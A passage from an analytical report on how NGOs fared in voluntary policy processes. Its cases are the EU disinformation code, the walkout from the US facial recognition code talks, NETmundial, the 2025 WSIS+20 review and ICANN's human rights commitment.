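Google called the fact-checking measures neither "relevant, pertinent, nor practicable" for its services. LinkedIn considered them disproportionate to its risks, although it had rated election misinformation as a high risk in its own risk assessment. LinkedIn gave "auditing challenges" as a reason for dropping other measures, such as those on media literacy. Google, Microsoft and TikTok withdrew from the chapter on political advertising because they ban such adverts. Democracy Reporting International replied that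 the public still needs to know how well the companies enforce their bans, since political actors had got around TikTok's ban during elections in Romania.

The code's wording hardly changed in 2025 apart from technical edits, so comparing the 2022 and 2025 texts would not show how much less it required the platforms to do.

### What independent assessments found

Compliance was patchy before the withdrawals. Mündges and Park (2024), in *But did they really?*, analysed the first platform reports under the strengthened code, from early 2023, and found that the platforms complied only partly and that some of the data was missing or unreliable. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), a signatory, reached a similar conclusion about the second half of 2024. *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (EFCSN, 2025) added that some platforms that had ignored their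 commitments for years were now formally abandoning them while still presenting themselves as signatories.

In *Accountability in name only*, Botan (2026) compared platforms' reports with a survey of fact-checkers from 21 EU countries. Botan rated Microsoft's cooperation with fact-checkers as low, and that of Meta, Google and TikTok as partial. Only TikTok was rated above low for giving fact-checkers access to data. Fact-checkers rated their partnerships with Meta and Google as good or fair, but rarely learned whether their work had led a platform to label or demote a post. Botan concludes that fact-checkers are "included without being empowered". The survey is small, covering only four agreements with TikTok and two with YouTube, so its ratings of individual platforms are rough.

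EFCSN's *The Great Retreat* (2026) describes Meta's fact-checking programme in Europe as the best practice in the industry. It cites an academic study which found that the programme reduces the reach of misinformation and makes users more likely to delete posts that fact-checkers have disputed. But Meta ended the equivalent programme in the United States in 2025 and has said it will keep reviewing whether the European commitments apply to it.

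The first reports since the code was recognised under the DSA appeared in March 2026 and cover the second half of 2025, according to the European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). In July 2026, EU DisinfoLab (2026) argued that the code still lacks enforcement power and a definition of success. In its view, what matters is whether those who spread disinformation lose reach and revenue, and counting labels and deleted posts measures only activity. Its complaints about enforcement and the definition of success were also among the four that the Sounding Board made almost eight years earlier.

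### Whether the complaints or the law produced the 2022 code

The requests that failed in 2018 and returned in 2022 are the best evidence that the board shaped the agenda. The board's unanimous public rejection also made it harder for the Commission to treat the code as finished. The minutes of September 2018 show that officials proposed improvements partly to encourage a positive opinion from the board.

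However, the board was largely holding the companies to the Commission's goals. The original brief, in the European Commission's *Meeting of the Multistakeholder Forum on Disinformation* (2018), already called for clarity about algorithms, third-party verification and a measurable reduction in disinformation. The board's opinion measured the code against the objectives in the Commission's April paper, published before the board first met. The Commission might well have returned to the same gaps without the board.

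The proposal of the DSA helps explain why the companies gave way. In 2018 the board and the Commission pressed for some of the same changes and failed, when the Commission could only say that it might regulate later. By the second round of drafting, the Commission had proposed the DSA and the signatories intended to use the new code under that law, so refusing similar demands had become riskier.

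The events of 2025 also suggest that the law mattered more than the NGOs' role. Civil society had a stronger formal position than in 2018, as signatories with seats on the task-force, but the platforms still dropped the commitments. The DSA had encouraged companies to sign, but it then gave them a reason to commit to less, because it made each commitment auditable while leaving them free to choose which ones to keep. American politics is a rival explanation. Mark Zuckerberg announced the end of Meta's US fact-checking programme on 7 January 2025, shortly before a US administration hostile to European platform rules took office. The two pressures arrived in the same month and are hard to separate, although LinkedIn's complaint about audits suggests that the law played some part.

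The companies therefore probably accepted a stricter text in 2022 mostly because of the legal backstop. NGOs seem to have influenced some details of the text, mainly through the Commission. The fact-checking chapter may be an exception, and it was also the chapter that platforms cut most.

### What NGO signatories could do about the withdrawals

The code gives NGOs no way to stop a platform from dropping a commitment. The platform must send the task-force a revised list of commitments with its reasons and discuss the changes, but it can then update the list even if other signatories disagree. NGOs had a say in the common text but not in which parts of it would bind each company.

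Civil society groups could still make withdrawals harder to justify. Democracy Reporting International published a count of the commitments platforms had dropped and checked the platforms' reasons against their own risk assessments. It also proposed that NGOs test the alternatives, such as Meta's Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections. Such tests matter legally because the organization reads the Digital Services Act as requiring a platform that rejects part of the code to show that its own measures work at least as well.

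Fact-checkers put a similar argument to the regulator. EFCSN (2025) wanted platforms either to sign the fact-checking commitments or to give up the protection the code offers under the DSA. In 2026 it asked the Commission to investigate whether the cuts breach the law. Although it did not strictly have to, it had also filed its own signatory report, EFCSN's *Report September 2025* (2025), and used it to monitor the platforms. Despite these efforts, Google's and Microsoft's services had not rejoined the fact-checking chapter by March 2026.

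Leaving was another option, but it would have meant giving up access. Democracy Reporting International says its work with platforms under the code has led the platforms to make timely decisions against disinformation. EU DisinfoLab, which is not listed as a signatory, thinks the code has diverted NGOs' resources from enforcing the DSA.

New groups are still joining, including the French climate-information NGO QuotaClimat, which signed in October 2026 at the Commission's invitation. In the group's announcement, *QuotaClimat rejoint le Code de conduite sur la désinformation du DSA*, Torrente (2026) calls the code the only way for many civil society organisations to deal directly with the large platforms. QuotaClimat will attend two plenary meetings a year and join three working groups. It also plans to use its data to help national regulators and to keep up political pressure on the Commission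 to enforce the DSA.

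## The US facial recognition code: privacy groups walk out

On 16 June 2015, nine privacy and consumer groups walked out of US talks on a code for the commercial use of facial recognition, which identifies people by comparing their faces with stored templates. NGOs that had signed the EU's disinformation code, by contrast, later stayed when the platforms cut their commitments. In the US, companies and trade associations continued the talks without the groups and finished a text a year later. Comparing the surviving drafts from before and after the walkout shows which protections disappeared.

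### How the talks worked

The talks grew out of a 2012 White House plan to strengthen consumers' privacy rights. The plan called on the Department of Commerce to bring trade and advocacy groups together to write codes for particular technologies, as Consumer Watchdog's *Consumer Groups Back Out of Federal Talks on Face Recognition* recounts. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) opened the talks on facial recognition in February 2014. NTIA's official record, *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*, gives the goal as a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct". No company would have to adopt the code. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, could sanction a company that publicly adopted the code and then broke it, according to Greenbook's *Our View on Facial Recognition Privacy Talks Breaking Down*.

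NGOs could propose wording, unlike the advisory board for the EU's first disinformation code. NTIA's *Proposed Stakeholder-Drafted Text* (2014) prints rival versions of each clause and names the organisations behind them. For example, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wrote that a company "must keep securely" its facial recognition data, and trade associations suggested "commercially reasonable measures" instead. The participants worked towards consensus, so the groups had no votes to lose by leaving, unlike Greenpeace when it left the Forest Stewardship Council, a forest certification body.

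The two sides started far apart. In NTIA's *Proposed Principles that Might be Incorporated into a Code of Conduct* (2014), the ACLU asked for informed, written consent before a company adds anyone to a face recognition database. TechFreedom wanted businesses to be free to use the technology on their own property as long as consumers knew about it. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade association, favoured addressing only actual harm.

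### The dispute over consent

Two large questions were still open after the December 2014 meeting, according to Eggerton's *NTIA Stakeholders Face Facial Recognition Decisions*: whether to exempt the prevention of fraud and theft, and whether the default should be opt-in, where companies must wait for a person's permission, or opt-out, where they may proceed until the person objects. Jeff Chester of the Center for Digital Democracy had complained at that meeting that it was "incredibly premature" to discuss data retention and security before settling people's rights, as Eggerton reported in *Stakeholders Vet Facial Recognition Guidelines*.

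The participants discussed consent on 11 June 2015. Alvaro Bedoya, who directed a privacy centre at Georgetown Law and was one of the nine who left, described the meeting in Slate (2015). The advocates first proposed that, with some exceptions, companies should get permission before using facial recognition to identify someone. Trade groups, Facebook and Microsoft rejected this. The advocates then described a person walking down a public street whom an unknown company wants to identify by name. When they asked whether any company or trade group in the room agreed that this required consent, nobody spoke.

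The groups argued in a joint statement, published by EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, one of the nine), that people can change a password but not their face, and that companies can use facial recognition remotely and in secret. They added that never requiring companies to get consent went against state law and the industry's own practices. Microsoft and Google both required users of their own products to opt in, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Privacy Advocates Quit Talks Over Industry Use of 'Faceprints'*.

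Industry groups had practical objections to requiring consent. Biometric Update reported that NetChoice, an e-commerce association whose members included Google and Facebook, warned that people might need written consent from relatives before tagging them in a family photo album. The International Biometrics & Identification Association (IBIA) argued in its draft that entering an office building amounts to opting in, because anything else is impractical. A shop also couldn't realistically ask known shoplifters for permission to look for them. These are good reasons for exceptions, which the advocates had offered, but they don't explain the silence about identifying a stranger on the street.

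Bedoya's explanation is that most of the industry's representatives worked for trade associations, which have no customers to offend. If half of an association's members fail to meet a standard, the association will oppose it or stay neutral. This is an opponent's reading of the industry's motives, but it fits the gap between what Microsoft and Google did themselves and what they or their associations would support in a code.

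### What the remaining participants agreed

NTIA said it was disappointed but kept the talks going. A smaller working group took over the drafting, and NTIA's *Agenda* (2016) shows NetChoice and IBIA presenting the resulting draft on 15 June 2016. Those present agreed on a three-page document the same day.

The table compares the final text, NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use*, with two documents that NTIA listed for the last meeting before the walkout. The demands come from ACLU's *An Ethical Framework for Facial Recognition* and are stricter on consent than the groups' final offer. The industry draft is IBIA (2014).

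| Subject | ACLU demand | Industry draft before the walkout | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Written consent before storing or using a faceprint | Depends on the application | None required; companies are "encouraged to consider" whether enrolment is voluntary |
| Sharing data | Written consent | Only if disclosed and necessary for the original purpose, or under a legal order | Companies are encouraged to offer some control over sharing with unaffiliated third parties |
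| Deletion | A right to access, correct and delete | A way to correct or remove data | If a company offers deletion, it should generally describe the process |
| Security uses, such as spotting shoplifters | No exemption | Exempt | Exempt |
| Counting customers or estimating their age | No use of the technology to determine age, sex or race | A general notice | Exempt |
| Verification | An audit trail of collection, use and sharing | Audit logs and periodic independent audits | None |
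| Redress | Correction and deletion as rights | Published options, including deletion | Companies are encouraged to provide a way to contact them |

The final text is weaker than the ACLU's demands in every row, as expected after the ACLU left. More surprisingly, it is also weaker on sharing, deletion, verification and redress than the industry association's own earlier draft.

The result also fell short of the enforceable code that NTIA had set out to produce. The document offers "general guidelines" and leaves companies to decide how to apply them. Its provisions usually use the word "encouraged", but those on protecting data use the firmer "should". A company that publicly adopted the guidelines would be making very few commitments that the FTC could enforce.

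### When the protections disappeared

The deletion clause is the easiest to trace. NTIA's *Stakeholder Issue No. 16* (2014) sets out three versions of it from December 2014. IBIA proposed that companies offer a free, easy procedure for removing a facial template and promptly comply with requests. The Consumer Federation of America wanted to also bar companies from then creating a new template without the person's express consent. IAB wanted companies to describe a removal procedure only if they had one. The final text takes IAB's approach. The advertisers had asked for this weaker clause six months before the walkout, while the consumer groups were still in the talks and could oppose it.

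IBIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Biometric Use* (2015), a draft dated five weeks after the walkout, still included independent audits, correction and deletion. NTIA's March 2016 draft of the final document no longer included the audits, but it still encouraged companies to collect and keep only the data they reasonably needed and to provide a way of correcting it. NTIA's May 2016 draft, which is nearly identical to the final text, had neither clause.

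Limits on keeping data had earlier seemed possible. NTIA's *Stakeholder Issue No. 11(a)* (2014) shows that in December 2014 the participants were working on a clause saying companies should dispose of data they no longer needed. They had not agreed what "needed" meant, and the draft listed three options. The final text asks companies only to describe their retention practices.

A few changes, however, strengthened the code. Between March and May 2016 the drafters replaced "encouraged" with "should" in the main security clause. They also added a suggestion that companies consider whether they might use facial data to decide who gets a job, credit, housing or healthcare. No source records who asked for these changes, but they came after the nine groups had left.

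Some of the advocates' earlier arguments still appeared in drafting after they left, though not always in ways that restricted companies. NetChoice's July 2015 draft, in NTIA's *Guidelines for the Collection and Use of Facial Recognition*, contained an exception for images of public interest, such as news and sport. A footnote attributes the exception to free-speech concerns that the ACLU and Bedoya had raised, although IAB had proposed similar wording in 2014. The same draft would have let people challenge a decision that used facial recognition to deny them access. The final text contains neither clause.

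### How each side judged the result

NTIA called the document the first nationwide guidance on responsible commercial use of facial recognition, according to Next TV's *Agreement Struck on Facial Recognition Best Practices*. Carl Szabo of NetChoice said developers now had "rules of the road", and the Software & Information Industry Association expected the practices to advance transparency and accountability. The document gives a fuller defence, arguing that detailed rules for every use are not feasible because companies use facial recognition for purposes as different as unlocking accounts and social media.

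Eight advocates and groups, including several that had walked out, replied in Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016). They objected that the code tells companies to consider risks without suggesting how to evaluate or deal with them, leaves "control" over sharing undefined, and doesn't cover the use of facial recognition to target marketing at groups of young children. They thought the code both confirmed that the walkout had been right and strengthened the case for legislation.

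The variety of uses is a reasonable argument against a single consent rule, but a less convincing reason to drop audits or deletion. IBIA had made the same point about variety and still recommended both measures for commercial biometrics in general.

### The mobile app code, where some groups stayed

NTIA's previous talks had produced a transparency code, under which mobile apps' privacy notices would tell users more about what the apps did with their data. Some consumer groups stayed to the end and helped to draft the text, which the participants announced in July 2013. But few participants agreed to adopt it, according to National Law Review's *NTIA Multistakeholder Group Reaches Consensus on Best Practices for Commercial Use* (2016). Next TV's *NTIA Launches Facial Recognition Standards Process* mentions complaints about both the process and the result.

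The two codes differed in more than whether privacy groups stayed, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of leaving. Companies can usually accept a duty to disclose what they do more easily than a duty to ask permission, so the app talks might have reached agreement whoever took part. The app talks do show that NGO participation was not enough to make companies adopt a code, which matters when judging how much was lost in the later walkout.

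### What leaving achieved

The privacy advocates' departure may have weakened the text. The audits, the correction clause and the limits on data collection disappeared after they left, and nobody remaining in the working group had a strong interest in keeping these provisions. If IBIA had included the stronger clauses partly to win the advocates over, it had less reason to defend those clauses after the walkout.

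However, the other associations had never accepted IBIA's draft. IAB was already pressing for the weaker deletion clause in 2014, and a Facebook representative had objected to detailed wording on retention. The same clauses might have been dropped in the final bargaining even with nine advocates present. The walkout also won a small concession from Microsoft, which then said it would support an opt-in rule if that were the consensus. This committed Microsoft to little while the trade associations were still opposed.

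It is unknown what the advocates could have obtained by staying. They might have saved the deletion clause, or endorsed much the same text. They might have prevented any agreement, although NTIA recorded only that "a group of stakeholders" reached consensus, so the others could perhaps have gone ahead over their objections. There is little sign that staying would have helped on consent, since industry had refused even the narrowest version after 16 months of talks.

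The walkout's effect on the document's authority is clearer. Bedoya told Next TV, in *Consumer Groups Opt Out of Facial Recognition Talks*, that the process had no "multi" left without consumer groups. NTIA conceded that such processes are strongest when all interested parties take part. Press and legal summaries of the final text reported the walkout alongside its terms, and U.S. PIRG's *So-called Multi-Stakeholder Process Was Skewed To Business* argued that the text was not a multi-stakeholder product. By leaving, the groups also kept their names off it. It is harder to say whether the walkout made companies or officials less likely to rely on the guidelines, because the mobile app code also struggled to find adopters.

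The advocates said they would do better with legislators. Illinois and Texas already required companies to notify people and get their permission before scanning their faces, and Bedoya feared that a federally convened code would undermine those laws. Lobbyists might have cited the code against similar bills in other states, although a voluntary code could not have repealed existing laws. Bedoya urged people who wanted better privacy laws to go to their state capitols. In *Privacy and Consumer Advocates Leave Administration's "Multistakeholder" Negotiations on Facial Recognition*, the Center for Digital Democracy instead called for tough rules from the FTC.

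This alternative existed before the walkout. Illinois had enacted its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008 (National Law Review, *NTIA Multistakeholder Process Finalizes General Privacy Guidelines for Commercial Facial Recognition Use*, 2016), and Facebook was already facing two lawsuits in the state when the advocates left. The ACLU had written in its framework for the talks that voluntary codes could not fully protect people without legislation. Leaving gave the groups more time to work on legislation and a public example of a failed code to show legislators, but no source links a later law to the walkout.

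Leaving the talks risked less for people in states that already had laws on face scans. The Illinois and Texas laws covered one in eight Americans, by a count quoted in The Intercept (2015), and gave them a legal right to refuse face scans whatever the code said. For most other Americans, the alternative to a weak code was no specific rule on commercial facial recognition, so the groups gave up a chance of modest protections now in the hope of a law later.

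## NETmundial and the 2025 UN internet review: open drafting and last-minute changes

NETmundial was a two-day conference in São Paulo in April 2014 on internet governance, the principles and institutions through which governments, companies and others run the internet. Anyone could comment on its draft statement, and NGOs had the same speaking time as ministers and companies. A small committee changed the text shortly before the conference adopted it. The UN also invited public comments in its 2025 review of two decades of internet policy, but only governments could adopt the outcome. Neither text is legally binding, so the specific obligations in them are recommendations to governments and companies.

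### Why Brazil hosted NETmundial

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was intercepting communications on a mass scale. Its targets included the mobile phone of Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, and the state oil company Petrobras. According to *Extracting lessons from NETmundial* (Brown, Esterhuysen and Betancourt, 2016), Rousseff condemned mass surveillance at the UN General Assembly in September 2013 and called for shared principles on privacy, free speech and net neutrality (the equal treatment of all internet traffic). In October she met the head of ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, and Brazil announced the NETmundial conference.

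NETmundial's official aims were to agree on principles for internet governance and on a roadmap for its future. Brazil's internet steering committee organised it with 1net, a new coalition of companies, NGOs, academics and technical bodies. ICANN helped to pay for it.

### How the organisers drafted the statement

The organisers first invited written proposals and received 188. An executive committee with members from every stakeholder group turned these into a draft. It chose issues that many submissions had raised, and kept a paragraph only if its members agreed on it and expected the conference to accept it. The committee never published these criteria.

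The public then had a week to comment online, and 280 contributors left 1,370 comments. A summary appeared the day before the conference, so the committee had one day to digest it.

In São Paulo, speakers queued at four microphones, one each for civil society, business, technical and academic experts, and governments and international organisations. The chairs called on each queue in turn, treated remote participants as a fifth group, and gave each speaker up to two minutes. This partly offset the imbalance in the room, where 38.5% of participants came from governments and 18.1% from civil society. But speeches and panels took up much of the conference and left only eight hours for working on the text.

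After each day's debate, two small drafting groups edited the text on a screen in front of observers. The observers were supposed to stay silent, but the groups enforced this rule unevenly. Privacy International complained in *NETMundial* that lobbyists took over the discussions and that civil society was shut out of important ones.

The text then went to a High-Level Multistakeholder Committee of 27 people, about half of whom represented governments and three of whom represented civil society. Observers could watch this meeting too, but the public had no further chance to comment on the changes committee members requested. The final plenary adopted the statement by acclamation the same evening. Russia, India and Cuba criticised it, as did the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 on behalf of some civil society participants.

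### What civil society asked for and lost

The table covers four of civil society's main demands. Its sources are the study by Brown and colleagues, Privacy International's account, *NetMundial* by Access Now (a digital rights group that took part), and *World internet cup in Brazil* by the journalist Ermert (2014).

| Issue | Civil society's demand | Final text | Who objected | When the demand failed |
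|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance | Call it inherently disproportionate and a threat to privacy | It "undermines trust"; states should review their practices | US and UK governments | At least partly in the last committee |
| Necessary and Proportionate Principles | Use them as the standard for surveillance | No reference | Probably governments | After an earlier draft had included them |
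| Net neutrality | Recognise it as a principle | Left for further discussion | Companies | During the conference |
| Liability of online intermediaries | Limit it, with safeguards for due process | Limits should also promote economic growth | France and film studios | Near the end, partly in the last committee |

Civil society groups thought mass collection of data could never be lawful, because it affects everyone, whether or not they are under suspicion. The US said in its submission that mass surveillance should follow states' obligations under human rights law, which implies that some of it can be lawful. The UK pointed out that human rights law does not mention mass surveillance. Ermert found the final text very close to the US wording. According to Brown and colleagues, the last committee also deleted some text on mass surveillance at the US government's request.

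Accounts differ on whether the adopted statement kept a sentence stating that "mass and arbitrary surveillance" undermines trust in the internet. Privacy International reported that the final roadmap had dropped it, but Access Now and Milton Mueller of the Internet Governance Project, a research group, both quote it from the adopted statement, so it seems to have survived. Mueller thought the word "arbitrary" gave the US and UK an escape clause, because they describe their surveillance as targeted. Privacy International quotes the same word from the draft, so the last committee probably did not add it.

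The Necessary and Proportionate Principles are standards written by NGOs for when states may monitor communications, and more than 400 organisations had signed them. A reference to them in the statement would have given campaigners a detailed test to hold governments to, unlike a general promise to respect privacy. Access Now suspected that governments unwilling to endorse the principles had the reference removed. The reference may have been part of the text that the US asked to delete, but no source confirms this.

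The attempt to include net neutrality failed in open debate. Representatives of Microsoft, AT&T, Cisco and other companies, speaking for the International Chamber of Commerce, lined up to ask the conference to leave it out because countries disagreed about it. Brazil supported the principle, and Rousseff had opened the conference by signing a national law that included it. Equal speaking time didn't help civil society much because the organisers were looking for rough consensus, and a long queue of objectors was evidence that there was none. One interviewee of Brown and colleagues feared that consensus gives powerful companies a veto.

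Intermediaries, the companies that carry or host other people's content, such as internet providers and social networks, have a reason to remove lawful posts as a precaution if courts can hold them liable for what users post. Internet providers had also asked for protection from liability, so civil society had business allies on this issue. A clause on limiting liability appeared towards the end of the conference. France then had the last committee change it to mention economic growth, which some participants read as a reference to enforcing copyright. The clause also encourages cooperation against illegal activity "consistent with fair process", but Access Now thought this fell short of due process.

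The film industry and its allies also obtained a change requiring the right to share information to be "consistent with the rights of authors and creators as established in law". Access Now attributed this change to intensive lobbying by companies and noted that the text left out access to knowledge, which would have balanced it.

### Whether the statement was a failure

Civil society groups said in a closing statement that the text did not go far enough on surveillance and net neutrality. Privacy International called its privacy protections "timid". Access Now was more positive. It welcomed the principle that people's offline rights also apply online and noted that the wording on free expression had improved during the conference.

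Mueller replied that the critics had "missed the point". He argued that national governments mostly decide specific policies such as net neutrality, and that the real dispute at NETmundial was over who should govern the internet globally. He compared the NETmundial statement with the Tunis Agenda, which governments adopted in 2005 at the UN's World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS). The Tunis Agenda calls for "multilateral" management of the internet and describes policy authority as the sovereign right of states. The NETmundial statement calls for "multistakeholder" processes in which everyone affected can take part.

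Robin Gross of IP Justice, an NGO that opposed the copyright language, took a similar view in *A Civil Society Perspective on NETmundial Final Outcome*, published on CircleID. Gross conceded that civil society had been "out-lobbied" on specific wording in the final hours, but suggested that it may have had to accept this to win broader principles such as openness, accountability and equality.

A reader who replied to Mueller's post doubted that an informal meeting could override a formal declaration by heads of state. The reader also pointed out that the NETmundial statement still refers to stakeholders' "respective roles and responsibilities", a phrase from the Tunis Agenda. Brown and colleagues report that Brazil asked the last committee to add the reference to roles, so the principles on procedure were weakened in the same meeting as the clause on surveillance. Mueller defends the statement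 by pointing to its call for a flexible reading of the roles, but Access Now thought it should have avoided the phrase.

Even if Mueller is right about the size of the procedural gain, civil society may not have caused it. Another reader argued in reply to the post that the gain also served the United States, because companies and NGOs side with it more often than with Russia or China on openness and free speech. If so, the US government had its own reasons to accept these principles, while it resisted stronger language on surveillance.

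Access Now argued that the statement was still better than one that governments would have negotiated among themselves. This is doubtful for surveillance, because the statement's call for states to review their surveillance practices repeats a resolution that states had written and passed in the UN General Assembly a few months earlier. One interviewee in the study by Brown and colleagues thought the resolution dealt with surveillance more substantively than the NETmundial statement did.

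### Whose comments counted

Brown and colleagues, writing for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an NGO network, tried to measure whose input had shaped the statement. They used joint research with DiploFoundation and a Brazilian university centre. DiploFoundation used software to compare the vocabulary of 181 written contributions with that of the final text. Governments' contributions were the most similar overall, followed at a distance by those from civil society and business, while academics' were the least similar. But the most similar individual document came from an NGO, the Center for Democracy & Technology, followed by those from Poland and Argentina.

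This is a form of preference attainment, so the similarity it measures doesn't prove influence. Diplomats tend to write in phrases that governments have already agreed on elsewhere, and a Brazilian diplomat advised the drafters on how to stay consistent with such phrases. Governments' submissions might therefore resemble the final text even if nobody had read them. Comparing vocabulary also can't show whether a document lost an important clause.

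The study also analysed 167 survey responses from participants. Respondents thought the statement represented governments' interests best and civil society's worst. Every stakeholder group thought civil society should have had more influence. Almost half of respondents did not know who had written the first draft, and only 27% thought the stakeholder groups had equal representation in the drafting groups. Even so, about 90% wanted future conferences to collect written input in advance, and respondents generally valued the process more than the statement it produced.

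The sources on NETmundial are less independent than they look. Deborah Brown, the study's lead author, also wrote Access Now's 2014 assessment, and civil society was the largest group of survey respondents. However, the study names the government or organisation behind four late changes, which is more detail than most codes' records provide.

One of these changes weakened a clause that Mueller's own group, the Internet Governance Project, had persuaded the drafters to include. The clause called for separating ICANN's policy-making from its technical management of the domain name system. ICANN lobbied against it, and the drafters removed it and then put it back. The last committee diluted it at ICANN's suggestion, and the final text says only that it is desirable to discuss "the adequate relation" between the two functions. The original clause would have restricted ICANN, which helped fund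 the conference and whose chief executive was one of its co-chairs.

### The UN review of 2025

The Tunis summit had also created the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting on internet policy that is open to anyone and makes no binding decisions. The General Assembly reviews the summit's results every ten years. *Civil Society Participation in the Negotiations of the Ten Year Overall Review* (Nagaraj, 2016) found that states drove the first review, in 2015, and that civil society had less institutional support than at the original summit.

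Two diplomats led the drafting of the second review, known as WSIS+20. They published an outline in June 2025 and a full text, the Zero Draft, at the end of August. The Zero Draft received more than 100 written comments, according to a CircleID account of the negotiations. The table shows how later versions treated two subjects.

| Version | Surveillance technology | Internet Governance Forum |
|---|---|---|
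| Zero Draft, August | States should use targeted surveillance only where legal, necessary and proportionate, and victims should have a remedy | Permanent, with funding proposals to follow |
| Revision 1, 7 November | These safeguards are gone; journalists should be able to work without surveillance | Permanent, with funding proposals to follow |
| Revision 2, 3 December | Surveillance companies should respect human rights; the safeguards on states are still absent | Permanent, with a UN secretariat and "appropriate staffing and resources" |
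| Adopted text, 17 December | Human rights language stays at the level of earlier UN agreements | Permanent, with a new dialogue for governments in which others can take part |

The safeguards were in the *Zero Draft of the WSIS+20 Outcome Document*, in a copy circulated by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2025). The draft also asked states to refrain from "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance" in general. GDRC-WSIS (2025), a coalition of digital rights groups, welcomed the draft's tests of necessity and proportionality and proposed firmer wording. ARTICLE 19 (2025) wanted states to stop using any digital technology that is fundamentally incompatible with human rights. The groups had support from at least one government, Switzerland (2025), which listed safeguards against surveillance among the elements to preserve.

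Revision 1, which the United Nations (2025) published in November, deleted the safeguards and narrowed the general clause to internet shutdowns and similar measures. It also dropped whistleblowers from a list of people states should protect. CADE's *Revision 1 of the WSIS+20 outcome document released* (2025) traces the narrower clause to the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. No public record identifies the states that asked for the deletions. Global Partners Digital's *WSIS+20* (2025) reports that some states in the G77, a large group of developing countries, strongly opposed firmer human rights language, while others wanted more of it.

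Civil society had time to object. UN DESA's *WSIS+20 Stakeholder Consultations Summary* (2025) records that participants in a consultation on 14 November asked for the protections to be restored. GDRC-WSIS (2025) repeated the request six days later and also asked the drafters to restore paragraphs on electronic waste and online violence.

According to CADE's *Revision 2 of the WSIS+20 outcome document released* (2025), the drafters restored versions of the waste and violence paragraphs in Revision 2 but not the surveillance safeguards. Instead, the United Nations (2025) text called on surveillance companies to respect human rights, which puts no new limit on the governments that buy from them.

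Precedent alone does not explain the difference. The paragraph on online violence matched language in the Global Digital Compact, which governments had already agreed to, but the coalition had pointed out that a 2023 General Assembly resolution already contained similar safeguards on surveillance. Governments may have found it easier to restore paragraphs that did not restrict their own security services.

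### Governments alone adopted the text

The United Nations (2025) issued a third revision on 11 December and a fourth two days later. The General Assembly adopted the final text without a vote on 17 December (UN General Assembly, *Outcome document of the High-Level Meeting of the General Assembly*, 2025). Only member states could adopt or block it. NGOs could submit comments, attend consultations and advise the two lead diplomats through an informal sounding board. In November the digital rights coalition was still asking governments to let observers attend the negotiations until the final stage.

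Global Partners Digital, a member of the coalition, judged that the adopted text maintained existing human rights commitments but should have been clearer about technologies incompatible with human rights law. It counted making the IGF permanent as one of the review's notable achievements. Until then, the forum had depended on the General Assembly to renew its mandate.

NGOs had supported a permanent forum throughout, and the firmer wording on funding and staff in Revision 2 matched what participants had requested in November. But the Zero Draft had already made the forum permanent, and the European Union and other governments wanted this too. The main late dispute was over a proposal for a separate segment for governments, which some feared would make the forum less open. The compromise was a dialogue among governments with the participation of all stakeholders, and its effect will depend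 on how the UN organises it.

### Principles and procedure against specific obligations

NETmundial's procedural recommendations lasted better than its critics might have expected. Its roadmap recommended extending the IGF's mandate beyond five-year terms and giving the forum stable funding. The General Assembly extended the mandate by ten years in 2015 and made the forum permanent in 2025. Revision 1 also took note of guidelines on multistakeholder cooperation from a follow-up conference, NETmundial+10, held in 2024. The same revision replaced a description of internet management as both "multilateral" and "multi-stakeholder" with a statement that internet governance must remain "global and multistakeholder", a change like the one Mueller celebrated in 2014.

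In both processes, open drafting was accompanied by more progress on principles and procedure than on specific obligations. However, some procedural demands did not succeed. ICANN weakened the clause on its own structure, and Revision 1 removed a proposal for the UN's inter-agency group on the information society to take advice from outside stakeholders. At least one specific clause did succeed, the film industry's reference to authors' rights. A better predictor of success may be whether a clause would work against a powerful participant's interests. A permanent discussion forum can't overrule any government, whereas safeguards on surveillance would give critics a standard for judging intelligence agencies.

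The open stages gave NGOs some influence over specific wording. An early NETmundial draft referred to the Necessary and Proportionate Principles, which NGOs had written and few governments would have proposed. But civil society held only three of the 27 seats on the committee that made the last changes in São Paulo, and none in the General Assembly.

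## ICANN's human rights commitment

Non-commercial groups have a permanent role in making policy at ICANN, whereas they took part in NETmundial for two days. In 2016 a few of them got a commitment to respect human rights added to ICANN's bylaws, although its board had wanted to wait. The clause has so many limits that it may not require ICANN to do anything new.

### What ICANN does and who makes its policies

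ICANN coordinates the domain name system, which matches names such as amnesty.org to the numerical addresses that computers use. It is a Californian corporation, but its policies affect people all over the world. One mandatory procedure lets trademark owners challenge other people's domain names. Another policy, WHOIS, required the companies that sell domain names (registrars) to collect personal data from anyone who registered one. Critics have long argued that these policies restrict free expression and privacy.

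ICANN's staff run the system, while a "community" of companies, governments, technical experts and NGOs develops the policies. NGOs mostly take part through the Noncommercial Users Constituency, which is free to join. Milan and ten Oever (2017), in *Coding and encoding rights in internet infrastructure*, counted 118 organisations and 415 individuals among its members. Together with a smaller non-commercial group, the constituency elects six members of the council that makes policy for generic domains such as .com. Milan and ten Oever think industry still plays the leading role.

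### How human rights got onto the agenda

In October 2014 the chair of ICANN's Board, Steve Crocker, "did not see any connection between human rights and ICANN", according to a meeting transcript quoted in Zalnieriute's *From Human Rights Aspirations to Enforceable Obligations by Non-State Actors* (2019). But advocates already had an opening, because the US government had announced in March that it would give up its oversight of ICANN, which therefore had to write new accountability rules. The Council of Europe had also published a report on ICANN and human rights, which Zalnieriute co-wrote.

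ARTICLE 19 chaired a new, informal working party on human rights, which had no power over policy. In February 2015, ARTICLE 19 published another paper by Zalnieriute. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary, the paper urged ICANN to follow the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights and to work towards assessing how its policies affect people's rights.

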